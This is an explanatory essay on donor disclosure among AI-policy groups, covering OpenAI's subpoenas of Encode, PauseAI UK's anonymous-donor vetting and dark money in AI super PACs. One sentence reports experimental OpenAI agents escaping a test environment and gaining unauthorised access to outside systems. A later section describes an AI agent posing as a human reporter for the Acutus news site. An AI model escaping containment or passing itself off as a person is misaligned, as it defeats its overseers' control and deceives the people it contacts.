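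Calvin waited until October, after SB 53 had become law, to tell the full story. He wrote that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate people who supported a bill to regulate it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are routine and that an AI safety group siding with Musk raised legitimate questions, especially one "whose funding has not been fully disclosed". He then published the requests. *OpenAI #15*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reproduced all nine with furious commentary. Mowshowitz sat on the three-person panel behind most of Encode's 2025 SFF grant, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the wording of the requests is OpenAI's own.

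Most of the nine requests concerned Musk. OpenAI asked about any role he had in founding Encode, any money from him, any coordination with him, Meta, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg or FLI, and a February 2025 bid for OpenAI. In another request, it asked Encode to name all its funders, with amounts and dates. But OpenAI also demanded all documents and communications about its own governance and structure, and about SB 53, which legislators were still debating.

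Kwon was right that Encode's disclosure is incomplete. A court might find a demand for every donor too broad, but it at least addresses who funds Encode, unlike the demand for everything on SB 53. Calvin said the SB 53 demand covered his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. A complete set of those could reveal a great deal about the plans of OpenAI's opponents and nothing about Encode's funders. Kwon defended "all documents" as standard language, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down. That may be how litigation between large companies works, but Encode had three full-time employees, and OpenAI could have limited the request to Musk's involvement in the bill from the start.

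OpenAI made a similar demand of The Midas Project, a watchdog group. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes its founder, Tyler Johnston, as its only employee. OpenAI asked for all the group's funding sources and its documents on OpenAI's governance and investors, but not for anything on SB 53. Johnston had taken no part in Musk's case. He wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, he said, OpenAI in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner group and former employee he had spoken to about its restructuring. Kwon justified the request by saying that the group had campaigned on the same side as Musk. That reasoning would justify the same request to almost anyone who publicly opposed the restructuring.

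### How the subpoenas ended

Encode formally objected and handed over nothing. Calvin says that OpenAI never replied. Kwon says that Encode's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, that most of OpenAI's questions went unanswered, and that "discovery is now closed", meaning that the evidence-gathering stage of the case had ended. The two accounts are consistent, and both imply that OpenAI dropped the matter. Musk's lawsuit failed in May 2026 without settling any questions about Encode's funding. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found he had sued too late.

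The theory that Musk was behind Encode now looks very weak. The one visible funding link between them is FLI, where Musk was only an early donor. Calvin has also criticised Musk's AI company, telling TIME after the verdict that it didn't know what to do with its data centres (*Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles*).

O'Leary's question about competitors deserved more attention than it got, because at least one of Encode's backers, Tallinn, has invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Omidyar Network led a group of philanthropies that invested in Anthropic in 2024, according to Grantable's profile of it. Supporting SB 53 would be a poor way to favor Anthropic, since the bill applies to both companies. Encode's campaign against the restructuring would be a better way, because it affected only OpenAI. There is no sign that either investor asked for the campaign,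 and an AI safety group had obvious reasons of its own to want a nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI. Still, Encode could reasonably have mentioned Tallinn's investment when it answered questions about its backers. OpenAI's requests named Musk, Meta and FLI but not Anthropic.

### The Stanford Review and "Pacing the Frontier"

A year later, the suspicion had moved from Musk to effective altruism. In *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleged "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown in AI development. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open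 letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, gave the letter "organizational support".

Wang ties Guidelight to the movement through its leaders' careers and political donations. One of them, Page Hedley, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund. Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025, well after FTX had collapsed, so the grant is weak evidence about Hedley and irrelevant to a letter written in 2026. The evidence about Encode is simpler. Two of its funders, including SFF, have EA connections, and Wang found both funders listed on Encode's own website.

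That is disclosure, and the support for the letter was public too, since Wang is quoting a published acknowledgement. A reader of the letter might not have known that Encode's donors include Tallinn, but could have found out in a few minutes.

Wang has a better case on coordination. Collecting 1,300 signatures from rival companies within a week of the disclosure takes organisers and probably some preparation. Two nonprofits openly helped. But showing that the wider movement planned the effort in advance would take more evidence, such as a draft of the letter from before the incident, messages about it between the nonprofits and their funders, or a grant to pay for it. The FLI and SFF grants on record are for general support, and the donors published them long before the incident. They show that Encode had money from people who worry about AI, but we would expect the same if its staff had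 decided on their own to help with the letter.

The signatories are also unlikely to be astroturf. They work for the companies that a slowdown would restrain, and many presumably hold shares that could lose value as a result. Even if some came to their jobs through EA, that doesn't show that anyone directed them to sign.

Encode had already responded to a similar suspicion in 2025, when Calvin said that OpenAI seemed unable to believe in an organisation of people who "actually care about this". His sincerity isn't really in doubt, but it doesn't answer a question about money. Encode could answer much more of that question by publishing the amount beside each funder's name, as PauseAI Global does.

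## Rules for disclosing donors

No law requires Encode to publish even the names of its donors. Much of what the public knows about the funding of AI campaigns comes from groups and donors that chose to disclose it.

### What the law requires

A US charity files a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and anyone may ask for a copy. The return shows the charity's income, spending and senior staff pay. Most charities must also tell the IRS who their large donors are, generally those who gave $5,000 or more, but they can remove the names from the public copy. Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, must name their donors publicly. Grantmakers also list the organisations they fund, so an outsider can often find a foundation's grant to a charity in the foundation's own return, but an individual's donation does not appear in any similar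 public return.

A 501(c)(4) group can lobby without limit and do some election work without naming its donors publicly, and since 2020 it hasn't had to name them to the IRS either. Super PACs, by contrast, must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in a year. But a 501(c)(4) can give to a super PAC, which then reports the group as the donor. Federal law forbids giving in another person's name, so a donor can't lawfully use the group just to pass money to a super PAC. However, if the group itself decides to pass on part of a general gift, the public will normally never learn who gave it.

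Even the strict rules reveal donors only after a delay. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) noticed in October that Building the Future, a new super PAC that favours data centres, had reported no donations but had just spent $400,000 on a candidate in South Carolina. It must have raised the money after the reporting period ended on September 30, so voters had to wait for a later filing to see who had donated it.

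A British campaign group that isn't a registered charity has no general duty to publish its donors' names. Election law can require it to register and report large donations, but only if it spends above a set amount on campaigning that could sway an election. Marches about AI policy between elections would rarely qualify. PauseAI UK is not a registered charity, because it engages in political activity, so it can largely decide what to tell the public about its donors.

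### PauseAI UK's policy on anonymous donors

Unlike PauseAI Global, PauseAI UK keeps some donors' names private, and its director, Joseph Miller, has published the policy for handling their gifts. He begins with the motives a hostile reader might suspect. A donor with shares in one AI company might want protests against its rivals, and an AI company might want regulation that suits it. Someone betting against AI shares might want a pause to lower their price, and someone betting on a rise might want campaigners to advertise how powerful the technology is. A foreign government might want to hold back British AI.

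Miller also explains why an honest donor might want anonymity. Employees of AI companies may fear reprisals at work. People who support political candidates may fear that the industry's super PACs will target those candidates. Others fund think tanks that avoid association with street protest, don't want appeals from every other nonprofit, or value their privacy. The fear about candidates is reasonable. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), spent $8.2 million against one congressional candidate in New York, according to Hashim and Irwin.

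Miller considered keeping donors' names from PauseAI UK as well, since a group can't do favours for a donor it doesn't know. He rejected the idea because nobody outside the group could confirm that it didn't know the names, and because the group has to avoid taking money from people under sanctions.

To see how the policy works, suppose a fund manager offers PauseAI UK £50,000, about half of its yearly costs. The manager has also shorted £5 million of shares in one AI company, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A 1% fall in the share price would earn the manager £50,000, the amount of the gift.

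PauseAI UK runs a basic check on the donor of any gift above £1,000. The donor gives a name, an email address and a country of residence, and the group screens the name for sanctions, political office and public notoriety. The check also lets the group add up gifts from the same person, so a donor couldn't avoid the next check, for larger gifts, by splitting £50,000 into five payments of £10,000.

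Donors giving more than £10,000 must also state their nationality, the name on the paying account, and the origin of the money, such as career savings or the sale of a company. PauseAI UK asks whether the donor is acting for a third party or a foreign power, whether they will still be solvent after the gift, and whether they have major financial interests related to AI. Index funds and other diversified holdings don't count as such interests, but a large bet against one company does.

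A board of four then decides. Its members are Miller, PauseAI founder Joep Meindertsma, futurist David Wood and AI alignment researcher Jonathan Bostock. The policy allows gifts from donors with a financial position in AI, but the board must make sure that these gifts come without conditions and return them if the donor tries to influence strategy. The board would therefore probably accept the £50,000, knowing who gave it, where it came from and which company the donor would profit from seeing fall. If the manager later suggested a protest outside that company's offices, the board would understand why and would have to return the money.

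If an adviser had recommended the gift, PauseAI UK would also want basic information about the adviser, and the board would decide whether to accept the recommendation. Miller's reason is that some advisers know so many donors that whatever they recommend is almost certain to be funded.

Outsiders learn none of this, so if PauseAI UK protested outside the company six months later for ordinary reasons, nobody beyond the board could tell that protest from one the donor had wanted. Asking whether a particular person is a donor wouldn't help either. Miller has concluded that the group can't confirm that someone isn't a donor, because people could then work out the names by elimination.

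The board itself depends heavily on the donor's honesty. It can check the name on the account, but a £5 million bet against a large company would rarely appear in a public register, so a manager who denied having any interests in AI would probably not be caught. Even if the donor answers honestly, a board hoping for another £50,000 may do what it knows would please the donor without being asked. The group also needs gifts like this to keep paying Miller, one of the four.

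Miller admits the policy is second best. He would prefer to publish every donation, but says much of the money now available to PauseAI UK comes only on condition of anonymity, and the group urgently needs to hire. He also finds it a little embarrassing that a movement trying to make a pause sound like common sense has donors who won't be named. His best argument is that giving to PauseAI UK would be a poor way to make money, because a march of 300 people is unlikely to move a share price by even 1%. That argument is much weaker for groups that spend millions on elections.

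### Public First Action

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, gives money to one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican super PAC. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argued that at least $5.5 million of this money came from donors the public can't identify. The group's only publicly known donor, Anthropic, had given $20 million on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections. Super PACs exist to influence elections, so the $5.5 million they received must have come from somebody else.

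The reasoning is sound if the group kept to Anthropic's condition, and there is no sign that it didn't. But it doesn't establish how many people gave the $5.5 million or whether they knew where it would go. The condition also limits election spending less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's money pays for staff, polling and issue campaigns, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

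Public First Action declined, as a general policy, to discuss its donors. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said it was amplifying the public's call for safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were "trying to buy". Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who had openly given $500,000 to the super PACs, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) in this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is standard, but the secrecy is harder to defend because Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top policy issue for AI.

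Transformer's funding from Coefficient Giving makes its criticism more credible, because an EA donor would probably favour the group the article criticised.

Reports of later gifts named more donors. In July, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a gift from Dario Amodei. Six days later, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported a gift that brought the company's own total for Public First Action to $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic still barred its gifts from being used in elections, and puts spending on the primaries by the Public First and Leading the Future networks at $50.7 million.

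In October, according to Hashim and Irwin, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047. This makes the money harder to follow, because a voter who looks up the pro-Wiener committee finds Public First, and the nonprofit behind Public First won't name its donors. None of these reports identifies the people behind the original $5.5 million.

### Undisclosed money on the industry's side

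Leading the Future names all its donors, which made it more open than Public First Action in April, as Transformer acknowledged. Its disclosure still has gaps. Brockman donates personally, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms. The AI company Perplexity, which can't legally spend on elections because it is a government contractor, has given $100,000 through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI.

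Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that almost certainly has other donors it doesn't name. In May, The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group hostile to the industry, publicised a WIRED investigation into advertisements that influencers had posted for Build American AI on TikTok and Instagram without saying who was paying. An advertisement that hides its sponsor and looks like one person's opinion is astroturfing, whoever paid for it. The newsletter Obsolete describes offers of $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. One offer went to Taylor Lorenz, the journalist who then wrote the WIRED article. According to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed*, OpenAI said it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had not funded them.

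Innovation Council Action, another 501(c)(4), supports the Trump administration's approach to AI. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a Utah filing that lists three directors, two of them senior executives at Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded. Craft says that it isn't a donor and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Sacks, who accuses billionaires of manufacturing distrust of AI, therefore has close links to a group that hides its donors, though there is no public evidence that he is one of them. The group promised $100 million for the midterms, but its PAC dissolved without raising or spending anything, and Hashim found no gifts from the group to other PACs. Public First Action has the worse record on the practice Transformer criticised, sending unnamed donors' money to super PACs.

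Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, links both industry groups to a wider campaign. It concludes that someone probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Few of the posts mentioned a sponsor. One was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

### Acutus and Model Republic

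One unusual case is The Wire by Acutus, a news site that launched in December 2025. In April 2026, a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Encode's Nathan Calvin for comment on an AI bill, and Calvin forwarded the message to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project. "Chen" had also contacted PauseAI in February. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was an AI agent. An AI-writing detector classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as wholly AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated. The site's public code contained a form with a button for generating story drafts, and its timestamps suggested that the final review of an article typically took 44 seconds.

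The evidence that Acutus misled its readers is strong, because anyone could inspect the code. Acutus called its work "independent reporting" but named no editors, reporters or owners.

The evidence about who paid for the site is weaker. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, was one of the few people to share its articles, many of which suited the interests of Novus's clients. One of those clients is Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Johnston shows no payment anywhere in this chain, and only about 15% of the articles were about AI. The others, on subjects such as drug pricing and New Hampshire politics, suggest that Novus was serving many clients. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the links to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising", which seems about right. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated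 News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), OpenAI and Leading the Future distanced themselves from the site, which stopped publishing articles after it was exposed.

PauseAI overstated Johnston's finding. Its *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a "trail of ownership" that appears to lead back to OpenAI. Johnston traced the connection through a client list only as far as a super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to fund, and he presents even that connection as conditional on his being right.

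Model Republic is a publication of The Midas Project, one of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, so it is not a neutral investigator. The Midas Project refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. Johnston once answered a question about its backers by pointing out that nonprofits must disclose funding details in annual filings, but a charity's public filing needn't name its donors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to The Midas Project* records $31,000 from Jaan Tallinn through SFF in 2024, a large sum for a group that, by its own account, had started work with less than $25,000. A reader of the Acutus article asked who was behind Model Republic and where its money came from. Model Republic could answer that fair question with a list of donors and amounts.

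### What a donor stands to gain

Tallinn has also invested in Anthropic, and much of Model Republic's reporting covers political groups linked to Anthropic's rival OpenAI. A small grant from 2024 is a poor explanation for that reporting, especially as OpenAI had subpoenaed Johnston in the meantime. But even a complete list of donors wouldn't show the investment, so a donor's holdings need to be disclosed separately.

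The law requires little disclosure of donors' financial ties to AI companies. Super PAC filings list each donor's employer, so voters can see that Jan Leike, who gave to Public First Action's super PACs, works at Anthropic. The filings don't show which donors own shares in the company.

Because of such overlaps, observers classify the same money differently. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI and a16z in an industry whose companies and leading figures have given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups for the 2026 midterms. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports $48 million in election spending by AI safety groups and individual donors, some of whom work at AI companies. An employee with valuable shares can sincerely want stricter rules, so neither label shows why a donor gave.

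A donor's holdings don't always show which policies would benefit the donor. A shareholder in Anthropic would presumably lose from a pause but could gain from safety rules that cost Anthropic's rivals more than they cost Anthropic. Curi says Coefficient Giving has close ties to top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, treats such ties as a reason to doubt the groups' independence. The ties are a reason to ask what a donor owns, but they don't show that the donor influenced anyone.

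Stan argues that if future AI safety money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, the groups that scrutinise those companies will depend on the companies' value. Even if every donor had good motives, such a group might hesitate to demand a pause that would wipe out its own funding.

### Comparing the options

There are several compromises between full publication and full anonymity. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, names donors and amounts on its *Funders* page for gifts of $70,000 or more. If PauseAI Global applied the same threshold to its donor totals, it would still name FLI, Greg Colbourn and Conjointly, who together gave 84% of the money, but not SFF or Lightspeed. The threshold would be far too high for PauseAI UK, because $70,000 is roughly half of that group's yearly costs. A threshold set as a share of income would suit small groups better.

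Another compromise is to publish donations as ranges. The Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists placed in major newsrooms, reports receiving between $100,000 and $1 million from FLI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. That range is too wide to show how much the centre depends on FLI. When a Tarbell fellow wrote about OpenAI's treatment of its critics, including FLI, NBC News mentioned FLI's funding of Tarbell in the article itself, which was more useful because readers would see it there.

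| Rule | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Named list with amounts, as at PauseAI Global | Who pays, and how far the group depends on them | Gifts from people who need anonymity |
| Names above a threshold, as at Epoch AI | The main sponsors | Knowledge of smaller gifts, including large ones split up |
| Private vetting, as at PauseAI UK | Names and interests to the board, nothing about individual donors to the public | Outsiders have to trust the board |
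| Declared financial interests | What a donor might gain | Some of the donor's privacy, and false answers are hard to detect |

Naming donors has consequences. Curi reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The staff could object because his first gift was public. Such pressure looks like accountability when the donor is the president of a powerful company, but a junior employee who lost a job over a gift to PauseAI UK would suffer the retaliation that Miller's donors fear. The case for anonymity is strongest for people with little power who give modest sums, and a sensible disclosure threshold would protect most of them.

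It is weakest for election money. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules for political spending. A narrow version would require a 501(c)(4) to name the donors behind any money it passes to a super PAC. That would have identified the sources of Public First Action's $5.5 million without affecting people who give to a protest group.

A group that can't survive without anonymous donors could still publish the size of each large gift and the interests the donor declared. PauseAI UK would report that the fund manager's £50,000 came from an anonymous individual with a bet against one AI company. Outsiders couldn't verify the entry, but they would know to ask questions if the group began protesting outside a single company's offices. Some donors would refuse even that, and PauseAI UK would have to do without their money.
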